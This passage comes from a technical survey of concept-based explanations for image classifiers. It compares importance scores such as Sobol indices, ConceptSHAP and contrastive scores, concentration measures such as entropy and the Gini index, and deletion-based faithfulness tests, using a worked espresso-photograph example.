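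*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) also computes the score by passing backwards through the network, redistributing the class score from layer to layer, starting at the output. It treats each channel, one of the layer's built-in feature detectors, as a concept, so the network's architecture fixes the number of concepts. A channel's importance for one image is the sum of the relevance that passes through it. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, the most relevant channel was one for dotted texture.

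Two scores from the 2023 framework, VarGrad and RISE, give flat or nearly flat profiles in the penultimate layer. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when we add noise to the coefficients. The gradient is constant there, so every concept scores zero. RISE dims all the concepts at random and averages the output over the cases in which concept $i$ stays at full strength. The other concepts are at half strength on average, so each score also includes half of their contributions, which makes the profile almost flat. The espresso scores are 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, and the shares are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. RISE still ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions, which is all that Fel and colleagues needed to prove it optimal in their deletion tests.

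### Sobol indices and the effect of squaring

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues replaced TCAV with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. They objected that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with distance from the output. This is a good reason to avoid gradients at early layers, but the objection does not apply at the penultimate layer, where the gradient is constant.

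CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number $M_i$, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and runs the result through the rest of the network. Repeating this many times produces a range of outputs $Y$. A concept's total Sobol index is the expected share of the variance in $Y$ that remains when all the other multipliers stay fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

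An index of zero means that dimming the concept never changes the output. Each concept's index includes its interactions with other concepts, so CRAFT counts an interaction between foam and coffee twice, once for each, and the total indices can sum to more than one.

In the penultimate layer, $Y = b + \sum_i M_i c_i$. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance $1/12$, and the variances of independent terms add up. This gives

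$$S_i = \frac{c_i^2 / 12}{\sum_j c_j^2 / 12} = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) notes that a linear model has no interactions to count. The index depends on the square of each contribution. For the espresso, the squares are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 30.

| Score | Foam | Black coffee | Cup handle | Saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
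| Contribution | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Sobol index | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| TCAV, rescaled | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| RISE, rescaled | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Gradient, rescaled | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

Every row uses the same classifier, image and dictionary, but the distribution of importance changes with the score. Importance is moderately spread when measured by contribution and perfectly even when measured by TCAV, but one concept has more than half of it when measured by Sobol index. Any summary of the profile, such as the Gini index or entropy, would also differ between scores.

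Squaring raises the largest share unless all the non-zero contributions are the same size, in which case the share stays the same. CRAFT's charts will therefore tend to look more concentrated than charts of contributions. The same applies to *FACE* (2025), an extraction method that also uses total Sobol indices, on the grounds that CRAFT's experiments favoured them over TCAV. For a single image and a linear last step, taking the square root of each index and rescaling undoes the squaring. For example, the square roots of 16, 9, 4 and 1 are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which rescale to the original 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

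Squaring also makes the score more sensitive to how finely the dictionary divides the image. If another dictionary splits foam into "bubbles" and "latte art", contributing 2 each, the two together still hold 40% by contribution. But their squares sum to 8 rather than 16, so their combined Sobol share falls from 53% to 36%, and coffee becomes the most important concept with 41%. The Sobol share falls because CRAFT dims the two halves independently, so their effects partly average out. In real photographs, bubbles and latte art may well occur together.

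### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty image one at a time, in random order. A concept's Shapley value is the average change in some measure of success at the moment it arrives. For $m$ concepts and a measure $\eta$, this is

$$s_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \text{ with } i) - \eta(S)\big]$$

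where $S$ runs over all sets of concepts that leave out $i$. The values always sum to the success of the full set, apart from any score the empty set may have. Concepts that are interchangeable get equal values, and a concept that never makes a difference gets zero. The cost grows quickly, since 25 concepts would need more than 16 million sets for each concept, so in practice one has to sample.

If success means the logit in the penultimate layer, each concept adds the same amount whenever it arrives, and the Shapley values are again 4, 3, 2 and 1. But Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the formula to something else. Their score, ConceptSHAP, divides up completeness, which they define in terms of accuracy:

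$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

A trained helper network first turns the concept scores back into activations. For a single class, the numerator uses accuracy on only that class's images.

Accuracy depends only on whether the right class has the highest logit. For example, if the helper network is left out and the espresso photograph has one rival class with a fixed logit of 5.5, foam and coffee together reach 7 and win, whereas coffee and the handle reach 5 and lose. Across all the orders, foam gets 42%, coffee 25%, the handle 25% and the saucer 8%. Coffee and the handle get equal scores, although coffee adds more to the logit, because they turn a loss into a win equally often. If the rival's logit were 9.5, the espresso class would need all four concepts to win, and each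 would get 25%.

Yeh and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with film reviews. They added phrases typical of a concept to the end of each review and measured how far the average prediction moved from its original 0.516. Phrases that openly condemned the film lowered it to 0.103, while phrases from a milder concept, with words such as "not" and "too", lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helped with weakly negative reviews that the stronger one missed. A concept can therefore matter more for accuracy than for the size of the output.

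ConceptSHAP is useful for identifying which concepts a set must include to reproduce the network's decisions. Contributions measure more directly how the evidence for a class is divided among concepts.

### Concepts that lower the logit

So far all four concepts have favoured the class. Now let the handle lower the espresso logit by 2, perhaps because the network associates large handles with mugs. The contributions are 4, 3, −2 and 1, and the logit falls to 6. Each way of turning them into shares gives a different profile:

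| Treatment | Foam | Black coffee | Cup handle | Saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the signed sum | 67% | 50% | −33% | 17% |
| Use absolute values | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Drop negative values | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Sobol index | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| TCAV, rescaled | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

Dividing by the signed sum produces huge shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 would get shares of 5,000% and −4,900%. Absolute values and Sobol indices both give sensible shares, but the handle gets the same share whether it counts for the class or against it. CRAFT's chart would show 13% in either case. With TCAV, a handle that counts against the class scores zero, the same as a concept with no effect.

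Some methods do not allow negative scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier method, interpretable basis decomposition, that rewrites the class weights as a combination of concept directions. The method limits the number of concepts and requires their weights to be non-negative, because people find negative weights harder to interpret. Its explanations are therefore short, however many concepts the classifier uses, and omit evidence against the class.

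Absolute values seem the best choice for measuring spread, provided that the chart also shows the signs. They correctly count a concept that strongly opposes the class as important and do not distort the relative sizes of the scores.

### The choice of baseline

To say that foam contributes 4 is to compare the photograph with one that has no foam. Zero is the usual baseline for occlusion, integrated gradients and Sobol indices, but it is not the only reasonable one. With a general baseline $u'$, the contribution in the penultimate layer becomes

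$$(u_i - u'_i)(v_i \cdot w)$$

Suppose that in the average espresso photograph the four concepts contribute 4, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting that average from our photograph's contributions leaves 0, 2, 1 and 0. Foam's share falls from 40% to 0%, because this photograph has no more foam than average, and coffee's share rises to 67%. If CRAFT dimmed concepts towards the average instead of towards zero, the Sobol indices would be 0%, 80%, 20% and 0%.

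A zero baseline helps explain why the network recognises an espresso at all, while an average baseline helps explain why a particular photograph scores higher than most espressos. A feature that every image of the class shares can therefore have the highest importance score with a zero baseline and a score near zero with an average one. TCAV needs no baseline, but only because it does not measure how much of the concept is present.

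In earlier layers, setting every concept to zero may produce an activation unlike any that a real image would cause, and the rest of the network may respond to it unpredictably. This matters less in the penultimate layer, where the only remaining step is a weighted sum.

### Why this class and not another

A single logit is also awkward to explain because the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose we changed the final weights so that the saucer added 5 more to every class's logit. All probabilities and predictions would stay the same, but the saucer's contribution to the espresso logit would rise from 1 to 6, and its share from 10% to 40%.

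Contrastive scores avoid this by explaining the difference between two logits. People often explain things by contrast too. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example that mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why an object is a teapot rather than a vase, although a spout alone does not make something a teapot.

In July 2026, Visser and colleagues proposed to score automatically extracted concepts in this way. They take a target class and a rival, which they call the foil, and apply integrated gradients to the margin between the two logits. They chose integrated gradients over Sobol indices because they wanted signed scores. With a zero baseline in the penultimate layer, the score is

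$$u_i \, v_i \cdot (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{foil}})$$

This score is the concept's contribution to the target logit minus its contribution to the foil logit. A concept that raises both logits equally scores zero, and one that contributes more to the foil logit has a negative score. In the example with the altered saucer, the extra 5 cancels out.

The table compares the espresso with two invented rivals:

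| Concept | Espresso logit | Coffee mug logit | Margin over coffee mug | Eggnog logit | Margin over eggnog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Black coffee | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cup handle | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Saucer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When espresso is contrasted with the coffee mug, only foam and the handle matter. Foam favours espresso and has 60% of the absolute importance, while the handle favours the mug and has 40%. Coffee had 30% of the importance in the ordinary profile but has none here, because both classes share it. When espresso is contrasted with eggnog, all four concepts matter equally. Contrasting two classes can therefore make a profile more concentrated or more diffuse, depending on which concepts they share. The profile would not change if none of these concepts affected the rival class's logit.

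Visser and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet50 with ten concepts per class. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, one concept from the beagle dictionary had a strongly negative score, meaning it favoured the foxhound. An ordinary importance chart would have included it in the explanation for "beagle". They also compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often. More concepts supported the beagle in this comparison, since several raised its logit while barely raising or lowering the ridgeback's. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network may confuse beagles with foxhounds partly because it has fewer concepts to tell them apart. The idea is plausible and easy to test on more classes, but two pairs of breeds are limited evidence.

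In a broader experiment, the team compared each of 12 target classes with rivals increasingly distant in meaning, from similar breeds to unrelated objects. For each pair, they altered the two concepts with the highest contrastive scores and checked whether this changed only the margin between the pair or also a broader distinction, such as dogs against everything else. The change also affected how strongly the network classified the image as a dog when the rival was close, like the foxhound, but was more specific to the pair when the rival was distant. Even the best contrastive concepts for similar breeds thus seem to contain much general evidence for dogs, which a finer dictionary might separate.

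Visser and colleagues took their concepts from the target class alone, so a feature that only foxhounds have may be missing from the beagle dictionary and therefore get no score. They suggest trying shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders. They also advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the dictionary reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The method also gives each class a separate importance profile for every rival class. In ImageNet, the beagle has 999 possible rivals, and its importance may be concentrated in a few concepts against some of them and spread across many against others.

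## Measuring how concentrated or spread out importance is

Scoring gives each class an importance profile, but 1,000 profiles of 25 shares each are too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce each profile to a single number. Most of these single-number measures come from work on heatmaps and tabular data, where the shares belong to pixels or other input features. The formulas work on any list of shares, but researchers choose the number of concepts, unlike the number of pixels, which is fixed by the image.

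### Counts, entropy and the Gini index

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of the total importance that belongs to the k most important concepts. In the espresso photograph, foam has 40% of the importance, coffee 30%, handle 20% and saucer 10%, so the top-1 share is 40% and the top-2 share is 70%.

One can also fix a share of the importance and count the concepts needed to reach it. The espresso needs three concepts to reach 80%, because the first two account for only 70%. *FaCT* counts pixels in this way to measure how large an area a single concept covers. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the class from those concepts alone. Its Number of Contributing Concepts is how many concepts one decision needs to reach a chosen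 level of coverage.

It extends the Number of Effective Concepts from *VLG-CBM* (2024), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. Counting non-zero values treats a tiny value the same as a large one, a weakness that Hurley and Rickard point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008).

Shannon entropy uses every share. For shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

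where a share of zero adds nothing. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it is a number of concepts. If $m$ concepts have equal shares, $e^H$ is exactly $m$, and if one concept has everything, it is 1. The espresso has an entropy of 1.28 and an effective number of concepts of 3.6, so its importance is spread almost as widely as it would be over four equal concepts. Despite the similar name, this is a different quantity from the Number of Effective Concepts.

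*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed measuring an explanation's complexity by the entropy of the input features' shares of total absolute importance, on the grounds that people cannot process much information at once. *AlignSAE* (2025) uses the exponential of entropy to count how many sparse autoencoder features one concept is spread across in a language model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy may not match what people find complex, which only experiments with people can settle.

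The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}$$

For the espresso, the sum is $0.1 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.625 + 0.3 \times 0.375 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.375$, so the index is 0.25. The index is 0 when all concepts have equal shares and $1 - 1/N$ when one of $N$ concepts has all the importance, which is 0.75 for four concepts and 0.96 for 25.

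*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares heatmaps by computing the Gini index of each image's absolute pixel scores and averaging over images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised the average index on the CIFAR-10 photographs by 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about half a percent. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) applies the index to concepts. Its classifier combines named concepts into eight intermediate nodes, and the index is computed on the concepts' Shapley values within each node. A high value means that the node relies on a few concepts, but it doesn't show how many concepts a class relies on.

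The measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose one concept holds 80% of the importance and the remaining 20% is divided equally, either between two concepts or among 200. The top-1 share is 80% in both cases, and one concept is enough to reach 80%. The effective number is 1.9 in the first case and 4.8 in the second, because entropy also depends on how the small shares are divided. Studying low-importance concepts therefore requires a measure that includes the small shares, computed on the whole dictionary and not just on the concepts in a chart.

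### Unused concepts and split concepts

The table compares the original espresso dictionary with two variants. One adds four concepts that are absent from the photograph and contribute nothing, and the other splits each original concept into two equal halves. The classifier and its logit are the same in all three columns.

| Measure | Four concepts | Four unused concepts added | Every concept split in half |
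|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 share | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Concepts needed for 80% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The unused concepts leave the entropy unchanged but raise the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.625, as intended. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. The Babies criterion requires a measure to rise when people with no wealth join the population. The Cloning criterion requires it to stay the same when every person gains an equally wealthy twin, which is why splitting every concept leaves the index at 0.25. Hurley and Rickard admit that Cloning is debatable for some applications.

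For concepts, the more troublesome criterion is Babies, which requires measured concentration to rise when zeros are added. People without money belong in a measure of wealth inequality, but an unused dictionary entry may exist only because the researcher asked for more entries. In a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 entries, the espresso example would have a Gini index of 0.9998, and a class spread evenly over 100 concepts would still have 0.99. Chalasani and colleagues had a similar problem with images of handwritten digits, where even an ordinary network had a high index because most pixels are black. They therefore compared the change in the index between networks instead of its absolute level.

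Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln N$, also makes the measure depend on the number of unused entries, which plain entropy ignores. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, normalises entropy to compare samples with different numbers of feature groups. This is sensible when the document determines the number of features, but the dependence is a problem when the researcher chooses that number.

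The effective number, the top-k share and the 80% count allow a fair comparison between dictionaries that differ only in their unused entries. The Gini index and the normalised entropy require dictionaries of the same size. But larger dictionaries usually also split some concepts, and none of these measures can correct for uneven splitting. For example, if only foam splits into two halves, the effective number rises from 3.6 to 4.7 and the Gini index falls from 0.25 to 0.16. It is therefore safest to compare classes that share one dictionary, for which any of the measures is suitable.

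Some researchers fix the count instead. *VLG-CBM* recommends comparing the accuracy of concept bottleneck models at the same Number of Effective Concepts, and *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds that number near 30 for this reason. This makes the accuracies comparable, but because the researchers choose the sparsity, it is weak evidence of how many concepts the task needs.

### Which concepts hold the importance

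None of these measures depends on which concept holds which share. The espresso's gradient shares were 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, the same four numbers as the contribution shares in a different order. Both sets have an effective number of 3.6 and a Gini index of 0.25, even though the largest share belongs to foam in one set and to the saucer in the other.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes the same limitation in heatmaps, where a map concentrated on the object and one concentrated on a few noisy pixels can get similar values. A concept profile could likewise be concentrated on the wrong concept, such as the asphalt under a police van.

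A diffuse profile can be appropriate. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of aerial photographs labelled "forest", in which trees fill nearly the whole image. A good heatmap for such a photograph should be spread out, but the Gini index penalises it. Similarly, a classifier may correctly combine many concepts to recognise a class, and we can't tell from the measure alone whether it should have used fewer.

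Entropy is undefined for negative shares, so researchers have to decide how to treat negative contributions before computing a measure. If the cup handle lowers the espresso logit by 2 instead of raising it, taking absolute values still gives an effective number of 3.6. Keeping only positive contributions gives 2.6, because the handle is excluded. Bhatt et al. and Chalasani et al. take absolute values, whereas *FaCT* counts only positive attribution in its 80% measure.

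*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies language models, uses a third conversion before computing entropy. This conversion, a softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each score and rescales the results to sum to one. For the original espresso contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gives an effective number of 2.6 instead of 3.6. Doubling every contribution would lower the number to 1.6, although the concepts' relative sizes would stay the same. Unused concepts would also receive a share, because $e^0$ is 1. Ordinary shares avoid both problems and seem the better choice for concepts.

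### From single images to a class

Averaging profiles over a class can make importance look more evenly spread than it is in any single image. Suppose that concept A holds 90% of the importance and concept B 10% in half the images of a class, and that the shares are reversed in the other half. Each image has an effective number of 1.4, but the average profile gives each concept 50% and has an effective number of 2, the highest possible for two concepts.

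Averaging shares over images can make importance look less concentrated than it is in the individual images on average, but never more. The entropy of the average profile is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual profiles, and its Gini index and top-k share are no higher than their averages over the images. If a class profile is concentrated, the individual images are therefore at least as concentrated on average. A diffuse class profile can arise either because many concepts matter in each image or because different concepts matter in different images.

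Reporting both the class and image levels settles this. Dividing the class's effective number by the exponential of the average image entropy gives a rough measure of how much the images differ. The result is 1.4 in this example, compared with 1 if all images had the same profile and 2 if each image relied entirely on A or entirely on B.

Bhatt and colleagues found the same effect when they combined several explanations of a single prediction. If two explanations each rest entirely on a different feature, each has an entropy of zero, but their average has the maximum entropy for two features, $\ln 2$. They designed algorithms that look for a combination with lower entropy. This would be a poor way to summarise a class, because the result might leave out one of the two ways in which the classifier recognises it.

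Averaging the contributions before converting them to shares can also change the class profile, because it gives more weight to images with high logits. If the A images in the example had logits of 15 and the B images logits of 5, averaging first would give a class profile of 70% to 30% instead of 50% to 50%.

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel when averaged across images. A concept that adds 3 to the logit in half the images and subtracts 3 in the other half has an average contribution of zero, but an average absolute contribution of 3. Chalasani and colleagues prevent this by averaging absolute values over a dataset. Cancellation doesn't occur when NMF is combined with a zero baseline and a linear last step, because each concept's contribution to the logit always has the same sign. It can occur with PCA or with an average baseline.

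*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) defines a concept's global importance as its weight in the final layer and its local importance as that weight times the concept's value in one image. A concept with a large weight that rarely appears is then globally important but locally important in only a few images. Other papers average over images instead, so "global importance" can mean different things in different papers.

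### Prevalence and reliability

Fel and colleagues summarise a class without averaging away the differences between its images. They first find the most important concept in each image. A concept's prevalence is how often it ranks first, and its reliability is the classifier's average accuracy on the images where it does.

They also draw a "strategic cluster graph", in which each point is an image, coloured by its leading concept. They position the points by applying UMAP to the importance scores. UMAP flattens long lists of numbers onto a plane while trying to keep similar lists close together, so neighbouring images are ones that the classifier recognised for similar reasons, even if they look different. In the A and B example, the graph should show two separate groups, whereas the average profile shows only an even split.

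The graph for "lemon", made with NMF and integrated gradients, has four leading concepts: peel texture, the wedge shape of a cut lemon, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. Peel texture is the most important concept in 90% of the images. The pile is the most important in only a few, and the classifier gets only 40% of those right. The graph also helps explain mistakes, such as when the classifier labeled an orange as a lemon because of its peel texture and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

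The 40% figure does not prove that the pile concept causes the errors, since pictures of piled fruit may simply be harder to classify. It also comes from a small part of the class, because the other three concepts together lead in only about a tenth of the images. But it reveals a group of unreliable predictions that an average profile could easily hide, since a concept that leads in so few images may have only a small share of the class's importance.

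A concept can have high prevalence even when importance is spread out. If peel texture held 30% of the importance in every lemon image and seven other concepts held 10% each, its prevalence would be 100%, yet the effective number would be 7.2. The reported 90% means that most lemon images share the same leading concept. To find out whether each image depends mainly on that concept, we would also need its share of the importance.

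### What to report with a profile

A Gini index of 0.625 is hard to interpret by itself because the index depends on how many unused concepts the dictionary contains. The espresso photograph, for example, can have an index of 0.25 or 0.625. A report should state the dictionary's size and whether it is specific to one class or shared across classes. If a chart shows only the most important concepts, the report should also give the total share of importance for the rest.

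A report of an effective number should state the importance score, its baseline and how negative values were treated. With the same four concepts and a baseline of zero, the effective number for the espresso example is 3.6 using contributions, 2.9 using Sobol indices and 4 using TCAV.

Researchers should state whether the reported value describes single images or a class average, and in what order they averaged, took absolute values and converted to shares. For a class, it is most informative to give both the effective number of the average profile and the typical effective number for a single image.

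## Testing whether the importance scores are faithful to the classifier

A carefully reported profile can still misdescribe the classifier. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the classifier computes. Researchers mostly test this by removing concepts and seeing how the output changes, or by trying to rebuild the output from the explanation. The most common tests check only the order of the importance scores, but testing whether importance is as concentrated as a profile suggests requires checking their sizes.

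### Removing and restoring concepts

In 2023, Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from research on heatmaps. The first, concept deletion, has four steps:

1. Express the image's activation as a set of concept coefficients.
2. Set the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, rebuild the activation from the others, and record the logit.
3. Do the same with the next most important concept, and continue until none is left.
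4. Plot the logit against the number of concepts removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the logit fell early, so the score ranked the influential concepts first. Concept insertion instead starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts from most to least important, so a large area is better.

In the espresso photograph, foam contributes 4 to the logit, coffee 3, the handle 2 and the saucer 1. If we delete them in that order, the logit falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the average height of the curve is 3.75. The gradient score ranks the saucer first and foam last. With that order, the logit falls from 10 to 9, 6, 4 and 0, and the average height is 6, which is worse. Inserting the concepts in order of contribution gives logits of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an average height of 6.25. In the penultimate layer, the deletion and insertion averages for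 any given order add up to the full logit (leaving out the constant term), so insertion adds no information beyond deletion there.

The third test is a fidelity correlation. One picks many random sets of $m$ concepts, removes each set from the image, and compares the fall in the logit with the sum of the set's importance scores:

$$\rho_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i,\;\; g(u) - g(u \text{ without } S)\Big)$$

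Here $\varphi_i$ is the importance score of concept $i$, $g$ is the second half of the network, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over the random sets $S$. The correlation equals 1 if the drop in the logit increases exactly linearly with the summed scores.

Fel and colleagues applied these three tests to eight importance scores at four depths of a ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The average result on each test improved towards the end of the network, which is one reason they recommend the penultimate layer.

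The tests start from the rebuilt activation rather than the original, so they ignore whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Experiments in *FACE* suggest that this can matter a lot. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions. For the class "train", the network still gave the right answer for only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions. For "English springer", it kept the right answer, but its class probabilities shifted considerably. On ImageNet, ICE rebuilt the activations more accurately than CRAFT, but CRAFT preserved the probabilities better. A score can therefore get a perfect result on concept deletion even when the classifier treats the reconstruction differently from the photograph.

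### Why four scores are optimal in the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible result on all three tests in the penultimate layer. The first three are proportional to the contribution, and RISE is half the contribution plus a constant.

The proof for insertion relies on the logit being a sum of the concepts' contributions. If we can restore only two concepts, the two with the largest contributions give the highest logit, because any other pair could be improved by swapping a smaller contribution for a larger one. The same reasoning applies to any number of concepts, and each best set includes the smaller best sets before it. Restoring concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest therefore gives the highest possible logit at every point on the curve. For deletion, removing them in the same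 order leaves the lowest possible logit at every step. Fel and colleagues prove the general case with matroids, mathematical structures in which taking the best remaining item at each step always produces the best set.

Any score that ranks concepts by their contributions is therefore optimal for deletion and insertion. Sobol indices give such a ranking when no contribution is negative, because squaring nonnegative numbers preserves their order. When a concept lowers the class logit, their ranking can be suboptimal. If the handle lowers the espresso logit by 2, the best deletion order is foam, coffee, saucer, handle, and the curve has an average height of 0.5. Sobol indices and absolute contributions both put the handle third, which raises the average to 1.25. They do worse because the test measures how well a score identifies concepts that support the class.

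The requirement is stricter for the correlation. A score is optimal if it has the form $a c_i + b$, where $c_i$ is the contribution and $a$ is positive. All the random sets have the same size, so the constant $b$ adds the same amount to every sum and does not affect the correlation.

None of this holds for earlier layers, where concepts can interact. Suppose that the handle alone adds 5 to the logit, foam or coffee alone adds 2, foam and coffee together add 9, and the handle with either of them adds 7. The best single concept is the handle, but the best pair is foam and coffee, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) call the property that fails here monotonicity, meaning that the best set of each size contains the best set of every smaller size.

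The theorems are also less informative about the classifier than they may seem. Occlusion scores concepts by deleting them, and the test deletes them too, so occlusion would pass in the penultimate layer of any network. In that layer, deletion can catch a bad ranking, such as the gradient's, but the algebra guarantees a perfect result for a contribution score.

### Different profiles with the same result

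The theorems do not show whether the scores distribute importance correctly, because deletion and insertion use the scores only to order the concepts. Møller and colleagues make this explicit for pixels by writing both areas as functions of the ranking alone. Contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 therefore get the same result as their squares, 16, 9, 4 and 1, or as scores of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1.

The table shows the test results for four scores on the espresso photograph. TCAV is missing because it gives all four concepts the same score, so there is no order in which to delete them.

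| Score | Largest share | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 40% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sobol index | 53% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 28% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 40% | 6.00 | 4.00 | −0.80 | 4.50 |

The first three scores have identical deletion and insertion results, although the largest share ranges from 28% to 53%. The correlation does use the sizes of the scores, but squaring them barely lowers it, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Adding a large constant would make the shares almost equal, and subtracting 1 from every contribution would raise foam's share from 40% to 50%, but the correlation would still be 1 in both cases.

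The last column comes from a stricter test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a criterion called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that actually occurs. The paper discusses input features, but the idea also works for concepts. For the table, each score was scaled to sum to the logit of 10 and then used to predict the effect of removing each concept individually. Only the contributions predict all four effects correctly.

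Shanklin and colleagues show that opposite explanations of the same prediction can score best under different established criteria. They argue that users should choose the criterion that fits the claim being tested. A ranking test is enough to check that foam matters more than the saucer, but checking that foam holds 40% of the importance requires a test like infidelity, which checks the predicted amounts.

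### The Gini index inside the deletion curve

Deletion results are even harder to interpret when researchers use them to compare dictionaries or classes. Suppose another class also has a logit of 10, with contributions of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Deleting its concepts in the right order gives a curve with an average height of about 2.1, compared with 3.75 for the espresso. Both rankings are perfect, but the second class looks better explained because its importance is more concentrated.

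In the penultimate layer, this relationship is exact if the concepts are in the right order, no contribution is negative and the constant term is zero. The average height of the deletion curve, divided by the full logit, is then

$$\frac{1 - G}{2}$$

where $G$ is the Gini index of the contributions. For the espresso, $G$ is 0.25 and the result is 0.375, which matches the average height of 3.75 out of 10. A better deletion result is, in this case, just a higher Gini index.

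This may matter for a comparison in *FACE*. The method extends NMF with a penalty for changing the classifier's predicted probabilities, and Bhusal and colleagues compared it with ICE and CRAFT on three datasets and two networks, using 25 concepts. They tracked accuracy instead of the logit and measured the area above the curve, so a higher deletion score is better. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the deletion scores were 0.48 for ICE, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.89 for FACE, and the Gini indices of their importance scores were 0.54, 0.84 and 0.90. The three methods ranked in the same order on both measures in all six combinations of dataset and network.

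The formula does not apply exactly here, because accuracy is not a sum of contributions. Some of FACE's lead probably also comes from preserving the predictions better. Even so, the deletion scores are only weak evidence that FACE ranks its concepts more faithfully, because we would expect a more concentrated dictionary to score higher even if its ranking were no more faithful.

In the penultimate layer, each downward step in the deletion curve is the contribution of the concept removed, so the curve also shows the true distribution of importance, even if the scores used for ranking have the wrong sizes. Someone with only a Sobol chart could plot the curve and see that foam supplies 40% of the logit, not 53%.

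### Objections to deletion

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They point out that methods delete concepts in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and HU-MCD masks them. CDISCO uses grey pixels in one test and sets network weights to zero in another, while CRAFT sets concept coefficients to zero.

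Their first objection is that nobody knows how to remove all of a concept and nothing else. Setting the concept to zero is meant to do this, but research on heatmaps has found that common baselines don't guarantee it. Concepts from NMF can also overlap. If the foam and coffee directions are similar, an activation may still point partly along the foam direction after we set the foam coefficient to zero.

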